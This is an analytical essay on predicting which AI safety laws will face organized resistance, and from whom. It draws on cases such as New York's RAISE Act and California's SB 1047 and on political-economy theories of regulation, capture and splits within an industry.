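# Predicting which AI safety measures will face organized resistance, and from whom

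## What counts as organized resistance

AI safety measures are laws, regulations and formal agreements that aim to reduce the harm AI systems can cause. Many recent ones apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws regulating these companies, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. Congress has not yet passed one. Some measures have passed with little opposition, while others have met lobbying campaigns, veto requests and, in New York, an expensive effort to keep a bill's sponsor out of Congress. A forecaster therefore starts by asking who will fight a proposed measure.

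The idea behind a measure does not determine whether it will face organized resistance. For example, SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required annual outside audits of AI companies, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), two trade associations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did so that September. Illinois later included a mandatory audit in SB 315, which otherwise closely follows the California and New York laws. OpenAI has endorsed the framework that the three states share, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In December 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. That pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan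 (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. SB 1047 also contained much besides audits, so its defeat is weak evidence about audits alone. Forecasters do better to look at each provision, meaning each separable duty, power or penalty within a bill.

### A definition by observable acts

Organized resistance means observable, coordinated action against a measure, such as opposition letters, lobbying, veto requests, lawsuits, or election spending. An action is coordinated if an organization, or several together, decided on it. A professor's signature on a joint letter to legislators counts, but the same professor's critical blog post does not.

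New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act drew almost the full range of organized resistance. The bill, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Eight organizations and one individual signed a joint letter against it, which appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The signers included the trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, which both later asked the governor for a veto. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against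 the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Some of its Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor, and one of its contracts promised "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media. Because letters from the public can start with a paid contract, counting contracts is a better way to measure organized resistance than counting letters.

Lawsuits usually come later. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, xAI, which develops the Grok models, asked a federal court on April 9, 2026 to block a Colorado law before it took effect on June 30. The law requires developers and users of AI systems to prevent discrimination by algorithms. Governments can also resist, as the Justice Department did when it moved to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violates the constitutional guarantee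 of equal protection.

The definition counts only visible acts, so it will miss some resistance. Bores gave an early draft of the RAISE Act to the companies it would cover, and told Transformer that some replied with "very substantive engagement". Asking for changes is not resistance in itself, but it can be part of hedging, where a company publicly accepts regulation while working to weaken or shape its terms. The public record may contain only the acceptance. The advantage of counting visible acts is that two people who disagree about a company's motives can still agree on whether it signed a letter, and a forecast can't be scored without that kind of agreement.

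### Side, spending, forum and result

A forecaster has to predict which side an actor takes, how much it spends, where it acts and whether it wins. Predicting one of these well does little to help predict the others, as the RAISE Act showed.

Transformer found start-ups and investors among the bill's supporters, along with labor groups and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the split was not simply between industry and everyone else.

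The largest sums came after the legislature had voted. After Bores entered a Democratic primary for Congress in October 2025, groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $15 million in total on messages for and against Bores, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future paid for messages against Bores. It is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and its main funders are Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A forecaster who watched only the lobbying budgets in Albany would have missed most of the money. Molly White, an independent researcher, told Michigan Public that a major purpose of such spending is to send a message to other candidates who might support stricter rules.

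After lobbying the legislature without success, industry groups also turned to Governor Kathy Hochul, and by November 2025 they were pressing her to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

Opponents of New York's AI safety act won on some provisions and lost on others. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. The new terms cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*. They also dropped a ban on releasing unsafe models. The sponsors kept a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still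 got some wins* (2025). It is hard to say how much of the rewriting resulted from lobbying. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her explanation that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", an objection she could have had without any lobbying.

Election results are also hard to interpret. By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost. Bores's primary was the only loss in 11 races for Public First Action, the nonprofit on the other side. Since both networks win nearly everywhere, they are probably choosing candidates who would have won anyway.

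### The measures and the possible resisters

Most of the argument is about six kinds of measure. The examples from Congress are bills described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and none is law.

| Measure | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duty | Makes a developer publish its safety plans and report serious incidents | California's SB 53 (2025) |
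| Compute reporting | Makes a company tell the government about large training runs or large computing clusters | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 |
| Evaluation mandate | Makes a developer have its models tested or its safety practices audited | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Liability rule | Decides who pays when an AI system causes harm | The draft SAFE AI Act, which would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
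| Release approval, or licensing | Bars release of a model until the government permits it | The MONITOR Act |
| Limit on development speed | Caps how fast capabilities, or inputs such as computing power, may grow | The draft SAFE AI Act |

One bill often combines several kinds of safety measure, and similar kinds are easy to confuse. For example, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This differs from release approval, which requires an official's permission.

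Frontier developers bear most of these duties directly, but they do not act as a bloc. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which advocates stronger oversight of AI. Developers' positions also change over time. In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Open-weight developers release their models' parameters for anyone to download, and cannot recall a model or supervise its use afterwards. A liability rule or a duty to shut a model down therefore affects them differently from a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

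Chipmakers such as Nvidia sell the processors that large training runs need, and a cap on those runs could reduce their sales. Cloud companies rent out computing power, and compute reporting can require them to report on their customers. Investors have a stake in all of these businesses. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the start-up Perplexity among the donors to Leading the Future. Most start-ups are too small for frontier rules to cover, but many build on the large companies' models, and opponents of a bill often cite them. Trade associations lobby for many companies at once, so a member can oppose a bill without signing a letter itself.

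Groups with nothing to sell may also resist. Academics use released models in their research, and they signed letters on both sides of SB 1047. Advocacy groups usually support safety measures but will fight one they consider too weak, or one that comes with preemption, a federal law overriding state laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act, a draft federal framework published by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in mid-2026, drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. State governments defend their own powers. In June 2025 California's attorney general urged the Senate to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Orrick's *California attorney general, consortium releases letter* (2025), and the Senate did so by 99 votes to 1.

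Which of these groups act depends partly on whether their interest is concentrated (large for each of a few parties) or diffuse (small for each of many).

### The path from bill to court

In the United States a bill goes first to a committee, which may amend it, ignore it or send it on. It then must pass a floor vote in each chamber and get the signature of the president or, in a state, the governor. Opponents can defeat a bill by stopping it at any one of these stages.

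In Congress, opponents of a bill often only have to wait. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the chamber would not act on AI before the November election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, so a bill must attract both parties. President Trump also dismissed the urgency of federal AI rules in September, and Congress can override his veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

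Governors matter more than their late role in the process suggests, and what opponents can ask of them depends on state procedure. In California, a bill becomes law if the governor fails to act by the deadline, so opponents need a veto, as StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* explains. In August 2025, the Consumer Technology Association asked for vetoes of bills that had not yet reached Governor Newsom's desk (CTA 2025). New York's governor can also negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to make after passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The RAISE Act passed on June 12, 2025 and became law on December 19, so its opponents had six months to seek changes from the governor.

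Resistance can continue after a bill becomes law. Many laws leave the details to an agency, which typically publishes a draft rule and invites written comments before issuing the final one. Companies that opposed the bill can use these comments to argue over definitions and thresholds. They can also challenge the law in court, as xAI did, before or after the rule is final.

In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each amend it and must then agree on one text. No single official can veto the result, so companies have no equivalent of a letter asking a governor for a veto, and they lobby national governments as well as Brussels. Some of the detail comes after the law passes. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers choose internal assessments over external ones, as the Computer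 & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) noted while arguing against mandatory audits in New York.

### Who uses a forecast

Drafters can use a forecast to see who will oppose each clause while the wording is still easy to change. Bores said that some venture capital groups declined to comment on early drafts of the RAISE Act and then became some of its loudest and best-funded opponents. Knowing that in advance might have changed whom the sponsors courted, or how many resources they held back for the governor's office. Advocates also have to decide when to use their resources. Companies want to know which rules they are likely to face and which rivals will depart from the industry's position. Funders must decide where their money will have the most effect. Public First Action planned to spend in 50 to 60 races in the 2026 midterms, and a donor might reasonably ask whether spending on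 a committee hearing or a comment period would have done more.

Predicting that a group will oppose a measure does not imply that the group is wrong, and it may be right. CCIA argues that mandatory audits would add inflexible costs without making anyone safer. Supporters reply that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders. The number of signatures on such letters does not show whether audits catch dangerous models.

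Some opposition comes from people who want stronger rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so many state laws. Bullock's essay is commentary, so it doesn't count as organized resistance. In their letter to the Senate, the advocacy groups similarly asked Congress to set a minimum and let states go beyond it. A bill that did this could satisfy those groups but draw opposition from technology companies, many of which want a single national rule.

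## Why some groups organize against a rule and others do not

Technology companies that want a single national rule can hire lobbyists to ask for one. Most people a safety law would protect never contact a legislator about it, even when together they have more at stake than the companies. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Suppose a rule would cost four AI companies $100 million each and give 200 million people a benefit worth $10 each. The public would gain $2 billion, five times the $400 million that the companies would lose. But if joining a campaign for the rule costs a person $20 in money and time, that person would end up $10 worse off even if the campaign won. Any one of the companies could spend $20 million of its own on a campaign against the rule and, if it worked, come out $80 million ahead.

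Making it cheaper to join would not help much. At $1 a head, everyone would get the $10 if the rule passed, whether or not they had joined, and one more member among millions hardly changes the outcome. Joining would pay only if it raised the chance of passage by more than ten percentage points, while a company that spends $1 million needs to raise its chance of escaping the rule by just over one point. Economists call people who leave the work to others free riders, and the trouble they cause is the collective action problem. The four companies could also free-ride on one another, but each has enough at stake to act alone, and in a group of four everyone knows who has not paid.

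### What industries want from regulation

Olson's argument explains both why companies can fight a rule and how they can get one they like. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." An industry might want a regulator rather than a subsidy, he reasoned, because new firms would enter the industry to share a subsidy, whereas a regulator can keep them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in a new trunk carrier since 1938.

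Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

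Stigler's figures on occupational licensing bear more directly on resistance. Licensing usually raises the price of a service, but when a trade serves the general public, the increase is too small for each customer to fight. Veterinarians have a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock per rural resident licensed veterinarians later. For an AI rule, the equivalent group would be companies that buy a great deal of AI and expect the rule to raise its price. The evidence is thin, though, because Stigler looked at only eleven occupations and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

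Stigler's account of which groups are able to organize is more useful for predicting resistance to AI safety measures than his main claim, that industries generally acquire regulation and that it is designed and operated mainly for their benefit. He allowed for rules that plainly hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought them exceptional, and most AI safety measures would belong among those exceptions. An otherwise admiring ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of his article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation," also said that the claim was too strong.

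Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, rewrote Stigler's argument as a politician's vote count:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here M is the politician's majority, N is the number of potential voters and n is the number who gain from a policy. A gainer supports the politician with probability f, and a loser opposes the politician with probability h. Politicians choose how many people to favor, and how much to give them, to maximize M. Favoring more people adds possible supporters but shrinks each one's gain, which makes each less likely to act. Taking more from the losers leads more of them to oppose the politician, so a politician will stop before taking as much as the winners want.

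Peltzman concluded that no single economic interest gets everything, and that even the winners get less than a good broker could have won for them. Politicians can also divide a group by favoring some of its members over others. Governor Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act gave each side something, which is consistent with Peltzman's conclusion. If he is right, resistance should often end in a weaker law instead of the bill's defeat.

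### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that any one theory could explain regulation. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test the theory that industries control their regulators. The resulting 1980 book covers nine regulatory programs. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) reports that Wilson found the theory much too simple and sorted regulatory politics by who bears the burden and who benefits.

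| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread across many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | *Interest group politics.* Both sides organize and fight openly. Example: workplace safety rules, with unions against employers | *Entrepreneurial politics.* Those who would pay organize, and the beneficiaries do not unless someone mobilizes them. Example: a rule that cut off student loans to colleges whose graduates could not find jobs |
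| **Costs spread across many** | *Client politics.* The beneficiaries seek the policy quietly and meet little resistance. Example: price supports for sugar growers | *Majoritarian politics.* Neither side organizes much. Example: the creation of Social Security in 1935 |

The examples come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of a textbook on political analysis. In the student loan case, education officials proposed the rule, though no pressure group had asked for it. The for-profit colleges that stood to lose their students fought it hard.

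Most AI safety measures seem to fit entrepreneurial politics, because they would burden a few developers and benefit the public. The classification of each measure is debatable.

| Measure | Likely kind of politics | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duty | Entrepreneurial | Each developer pays little, so few may bother to fight |
| Compute reporting | Entrepreneurial | Cloud companies also pay, and may object to reporting on their customers |
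| Evaluation mandate | Entrepreneurial | Auditing firms would gain clients and might organize in support |
| Liability rule | Interest group | People harmed by AI are scattered, but the lawyers who would represent them are not |
| Release approval | Entrepreneurial | Established developers might gain protection from new rivals, as in client politics |
| Limit on development speed | Entrepreneurial | A cap could help whichever developer is already ahead |

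Release approval is the hardest measure to classify. If approval is costly enough to keep new rivals out, established developers gain from it, and Stigler would expect them to ask for it. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes similar effects that Peltzman pointed to in the drug and banking industries. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

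Other groups could also gain from a strong AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the incomes of many entrenched groups, including lawyers, media companies, health care and education. Those groups might try to use a central regulator to slow AI down. If they did, release approval would become a political contest between organized professions and developers.

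The legal scholar Peter Schuck, who reviewed Wilson's book, asked what to do when, as is common, nobody knows who will bear a rule's costs or receive its benefits. This is often true of AI safety rules. If a rule prevents a disaster, nobody can name the people it saved. The textbook chapter gives the similar example of future victims of gun violence, who cannot organize because they do not know who they are.

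The chapter defines its four kinds of politics by which sides are already organized rather than by who pays and who gains, because politics helps decide who pays. Organization is also easier to observe, since anyone can look up which groups have staff and lobbyists. But this approach cannot predict whether a group will organize, because it starts from which groups already have. It works best for groups that existed before the bill, such as trial lawyers or the US Chamber of Commerce.

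### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Scholars usually trace the idea to Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the 1971 article. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions hold for frontier AI.

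In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, excluding anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of channels of influence, invited additions, and asked which channels mattered most in AI policy.

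Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and companies' control of information about their own products in 9. The experts mostly feared weak rules or none, and most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. These answers are modest evidence against treating release approval as client politics.

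The counts show which channels experts noticed when prompted, not how well each one works, and they soon go out of date. At the time, only four experts called donations and gifts an important channel. One expert mentioned Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology, an early sign of the firm's later spending through Leading the Future.

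Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for regulatory capture in news coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, hiring former officials, ignoring existing laws and paying for research, and applied the list to 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers in the field had shared with one another, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

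Two researchers read each article separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same ones in 44 and none of the same ones in 35, then settled their differences by discussion. They ended up with 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the 100 articles. The two most common categories were efforts to shape public debate and ways of getting around the law.

These numbers depend heavily on which articles the team chose. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the shared articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. The list is also broad enough to include public complaints of unfair treatment, so an honest objection to a bad rule could count as a mechanism of capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

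The count of arguments is more useful to a forecaster. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, complaints about red tape in 15, and appeals to competitiveness in 12. Opponents of the next AI bill will probably use all three.

Regulatory capture and organized resistance can occur separately. A company that quietly obtains a rule shutting out its rivals has captured a regulator without resisting anything. Companies that defeat a badly written bill have resisted it, but this is not capture by Wei and colleagues' definition, because the public did not lose.

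Opponents of regulation also make accusations of "capture." Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations because they seem to serve the accuser's interests, and cite Andreessen Horowitz as one example. A start-up investor who says that large developers want licensing to crush small ones may be right, but also stands to gain if the licensing bill fails. A letter that makes this accusation and asks legislators to vote no counts as organized resistance whether or not the accusation is true.

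### Laws that passed anyway

Congress passed a demanding Clean Air Act in 1970 and extended it in 1990, although Olson's reasoning implies that it should rarely pass strict laws against pollution. Clean air is worth a little to everyone, while the cost of cleaning it up falls on companies that already have lobbyists. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, a 1998 essay on environmental law, Melnick concluded that Olson's model was seriously incomplete.

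One reason some companies don't fight environmental rules is that they gain from them. In 1977, eastern producers of high-sulfur coal joined environmentalists to support a requirement that power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke. The rule protected the producers from competition with cleaner western coal. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers," after the two groups that benefit when a town bans Sunday liquor sales. Melnick argues that the companies that profit are usually the junior partners in these alliances and could not have won by themselves. A company that would profit from an AI rule is therefore a possible ally for the rule's supporters, but its interest doesn't prove that it is behind the rule.

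Wilson's answer was the policy entrepreneur, who does the organizing that scattered beneficiaries will not do for themselves. Because organizing consumers was nearly impossible, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader instead labeled legislators' votes as for or against consumers, and the press and rival candidates spread the labels. Environmental groups copied the method with a list of the worst legislators, the "Dirty Dozen." In 1970 two politicians competed to be the policy entrepreneur on air pollution. President Nixon proposed legally binding air standards, and Senator Edmund Muskie, who hoped to run against him, answered with a law that required a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars.

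Advocacy groups need money to organize. Some environmental groups started with grants from large foundations, and others used the legal fees they collected when they won in court. Many members joined because they believed in the cause. The Sierra Club grew from 180,000 members in 1980 to about 553,000 a decade later, which Olson's theory cannot explain. AI safety advocates have found a wealthy patron instead. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, as much as a million people giving $20 each, but the gift also makes the group easier to attack as an arm of one company.

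Policy entrepreneurs are a good explanation for these laws in hindsight, but they are hard to predict. Wilson's table doesn't show when one will appear, which bill they will choose or whether they will succeed. Environmental groups pressed for clean air amendments in the 1980s, and the amendments came up in nearly every Congress of the decade, but they did not pass until 1990, after George H. W. Bush had campaigned as the "Environmental President." Melnick doubted that any simple model could predict laws this complicated. The textbook chapter's chart of the odds of passage for each kind of politics is only illustrative and not based on data.

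The table is more useful for predicting resistance than for predicting whether a rule will pass, because the companies that would pay have a reason to organize whether or not a policy entrepreneur appears. Their aims may change, however. Melnick writes that once regulated companies see that a law is coming, they look for the version that costs them least. In 1970 automakers preferred building two versions of their cars to building fifty, one for each state. AI companies that ask Congress for one national standard may be making a similar calculation.

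A lack of visible resistance is also a poor predictor of whether a bill will pass. The sociologist Paul Burstein took a random sample of proposals before Congress in 1989 and 1990. Most failed, and for many he found no public advocacy on either side. A bill that dies in committee may therefore have had no organized opponents.

### A race against a growing industry

A rule that meets little resistance today may meet much more in a few years. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the regulation of a new technology as a race. Policymakers do not yet know which rules would work best, and they learn mostly by watching people use the technology. But that use also makes the industry bigger, so by the time policymakers have worked out what the rules should be, the industry has more power to block them.

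An industry's political power depends on more than its market value. Callander says it depends on how many votes the industry and its suppliers account for, whether those votes are in places that decide elections, how sympathetic the public is to the industry, and how much money it has. AI companies have plenty of money but employ few people, so by this measure they are strong in money but weak in votes. Money can be enough to make an industry prominent, as it did for the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle.

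Callander suggests giving an agency clear authority over AI before the industry grows too strong. But agencies can weaken over time, as Melnick notes in recounting a 1955 warning by the political scientist Marver Bernstein. The public loses interest after a law passes, and the agency is left dealing mainly with the companies it regulates. Reformers in the 1970s tried to prevent this by writing strict deadlines into environmental laws and giving citizens the right to sue. Melnick thinks they largely succeeded. Provisions like these will probably draw resistance of their own, because they keep pressure on companies after press coverage fades.

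Callander argues this but does not test it. Three states passed frontier AI laws after years of rapid growth in the industry, so growth has not made regulation impossible. It may have made the laws weaker, but nobody can observe the laws those states would have passed earlier. Old evidence may be a poor guide to current resistance, because a measure that drew no opposition in 2023 could draw a great deal now.

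Callander's second remedy is to keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public appeal. In the best case, AI companies would compete in politics as they do in the market, and policymakers would learn about the technology from rival companies' lobbyists. Bores's primary was a contest of this kind, with AI money on both sides.

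## Why companies in the same industry take different sides

Splits within an industry are common. In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Alcoa was one of the bill's most vocal supporters, even though smelting aluminum takes a great deal of electricity. Noranda Aluminum, one of Alcoa's main American competitors, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico. BP backed the bill at a time when ExxonMobil still denied the threat of climate change. The bill stalled in the Senate the next year. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, used cases like these to ask why some companies lobby for rules that raise their own costs.

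A forecast that "industry will oppose" the 2009 bill would have been right about Noranda but wrong about Alcoa. A better forecast requires knowing how a rule would affect each company and how much pressure the company feels to accept it.

### Opposing, hedging, supporting or staying out

Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, built a model of company strategy from two factors and tested it on the creation of the European Union's emissions trading scheme. The distributional effect is whether the rule would help or hurt the company, and perceived regulatory pressure is how strongly the company feels that regulation is coming. Together they determine which of four strategies is most likely. The table adds the signs of each strategy that a forecaster could expect to see.

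| | Low regulatory pressure | High regulatory pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule would hurt the company** | *Opposition.* The company signs letters, lobbies against the bill, asks for a veto or sues | *Hedging.* It endorses regulation in general, then offers a milder draft, asks for narrower definitions or makes voluntary promises |
| **The rule would help the company** | *Non-participation.* It says nothing, which looks the same as indifference | *Support.* It endorses a particular bill and keeps lobbying for it when the bill is in trouble |

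Companies that would gain from a rule may stay silent when there is little pressure to adopt it, because speaking up would hurt them politically and probably achieve nothing.

Hedging and support are the hardest positions to tell apart, because in both cases the company says it wants regulation. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, call them strategic and sincere support, respectively. A sincere supporter asks for its first choice, while a strategic supporter asks for something it likes less because it thinks its first choice can't win. "Sincere" here means that the policy fits the company's business interests, so a sincere supporter need not be public-spirited. The difference matters for forecasting because strategic support can turn back into opposition as soon as pressure for regulation drops, while sincere support tends to last.

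Vormedal and Meckling traced American oil, electricity and car companies through climate politics from the mid-1990s to 2020. Most began as opponents. As political pressure grew, some moved to strategic support, and more became sincere supporters later, once new laws and technologies had changed what was profitable. Pressure alone usually led companies to hedge. European makers of PVC plastic similarly lobbied in the 1990s for a self-regulation program to head off strict limits on heavy metals. The six AI companies' voluntary pledge to hire auditors could serve the same purpose, though they might have been happy to do this anyway.

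This model is easy to misuse by working backward from a company's position. If a company endorses a weak bill, an observer can always say that it must have felt pressure. The model then fits any position a company takes, so it can't predict which one it will take. A forecaster has to estimate how a bill would affect the company's profits, based on what it sells and how it makes money, before looking at its statements.

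### Gaining from a rival's costs

A rule that costs a company money can still leave it better off if the rule costs its rivals more. Here is a simple illustration, with invented numbers:

net effect = −own cost + s × (rival's cost − own cost)

The letter s is the share of the difference in compliance costs that shifts as profit from the higher-cost company to the lower-cost one. Suppose a rule costs one company $20 million and its rival $100 million. If s is 0.5, the first company pays $20 million and takes $40 million in profit from its rival, for a gain of $20 million. The rival pays $100 million and loses that $40 million, for a loss of $140 million. If s is 0.2, both companies lose, by $4 million and $116 million. The lower-cost company breaks even when s is 0.25.

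Kennard reached a similar result with a formal model in which two companies sell the same product and offer campaign contributions to a policymaker, who then decides how strict a rule to make. The company with lower adjustment costs (what it must spend or give up to comply) gains from a stricter rule only if those costs, per unit sold, are less than half its rival's. With a smaller advantage, it wins too few customers to make up for the cost of complying. The formula above gives the same condition when s is 1.

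When foreign competitors are exempt from a rule, a company needs a larger cost advantage over its domestic rivals to gain from it. In a version of the model with four American companies and no foreign rivals, each company would gain if its cost of complying were below three-quarters of the average for the other three. If two exempt foreign companies joined the market, the threshold would fall to one half. Companies that compete with foreign AI models should therefore be less willing to support strict domestic rules, though a large enough cost advantage over domestic rivals could still make support worthwhile.

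To test the idea, Kennard looked at which publicly traded American companies had both reported lobbying and publicly supported the 2009 climate bill. Kennard couldn't observe what the bill would have cost each company, so the study used location as a proxy. A company's competitors probably faced high costs if many of them were in places that relied on coal power or had coal reserves. Companies whose competitors were one standard deviation above average on either measure were about 70 percent more likely than usual to lobby for the bill, though the usual rate was low. How much a company's own area relied on coal made little difference. These are correlations, and location is a crude guide to cost, but the results fit the aluminum case. Alcoa has long-term hydroelectric contracts that cover nearly 70 percent of its smelting, while Noranda's only smelter ran on power from a utility that burned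 mostly coal.

Companies can also misjudge their own interests, so their past positions may not predict their later ones. Xcel Energy, the largest utility in Colorado, opposed a 2004 ballot measure that required utilities to use renewable energy. After it passed, Xcel found that the rule hurt its competitors' older natural gas plants much more than it hurt Xcel, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

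This argument applies only partly to AI. In Kennard's model, a company's compliance costs grow with every unit it sells, so a strict rule raises prices and shifts customers between companies. But publishing a safety plan or paying an auditor costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. A fixed cost like that shifts few customers unless it delays a rival's product or drives the rival out of the market, so s is probably small for transparency rules and audits, and larger for release approval. Developers with low compliance costs should be willing to accept transparency rules, but competition gives them little reason to campaign for them.

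### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that profits from a rival's costs is the bootlegger in "bootleggers and Baptists," a phrase from a 1983 article by Yandle. The Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason for a law, and the bootleggers have a financial reason to want it to last, so the two groups can support the same law without ever meeting.

In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists, and a large developer with low adjustment costs could be the bootlegger. Opponents of AI rules already make this argument. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, warned that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers.

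One way to test the charge that a company backs a bill to gain an advantage over smaller rivals is to see what happens when drafters reduce the burden on those rivals. A bootlegger should lose interest. In Kennard's model, helping the higher-cost company comply can lead to weaker regulation overall, because the other company loses its reason to lobby. An exemption for small developers might therefore lose a bill some supporters as well as some opponents, but only if those supporters backed it for competitive advantage.

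### Why a united industry splits

Trade associations often make an industry look more united than it is. Drahos (2025), in *Breaking ranks*, followed American oil and gas companies through fights under three administrations over the same federal rule limiting methane leaks from new wells and pipelines. The study drew on 71 confidential interviews and on internal documents that a congressional inquiry released.

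Under President Obama, the industry's trade associations and more than 30 companies publicly opposed the rule or asked for a weaker one. A few companies favored it, but only in private. When the Trump administration moved to repeal the rule, 12 companies publicly supported federal regulation, with ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor among the first. Almost all the associations backed repeal. Under President Biden, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main association, announced that it supported federal regulation too.

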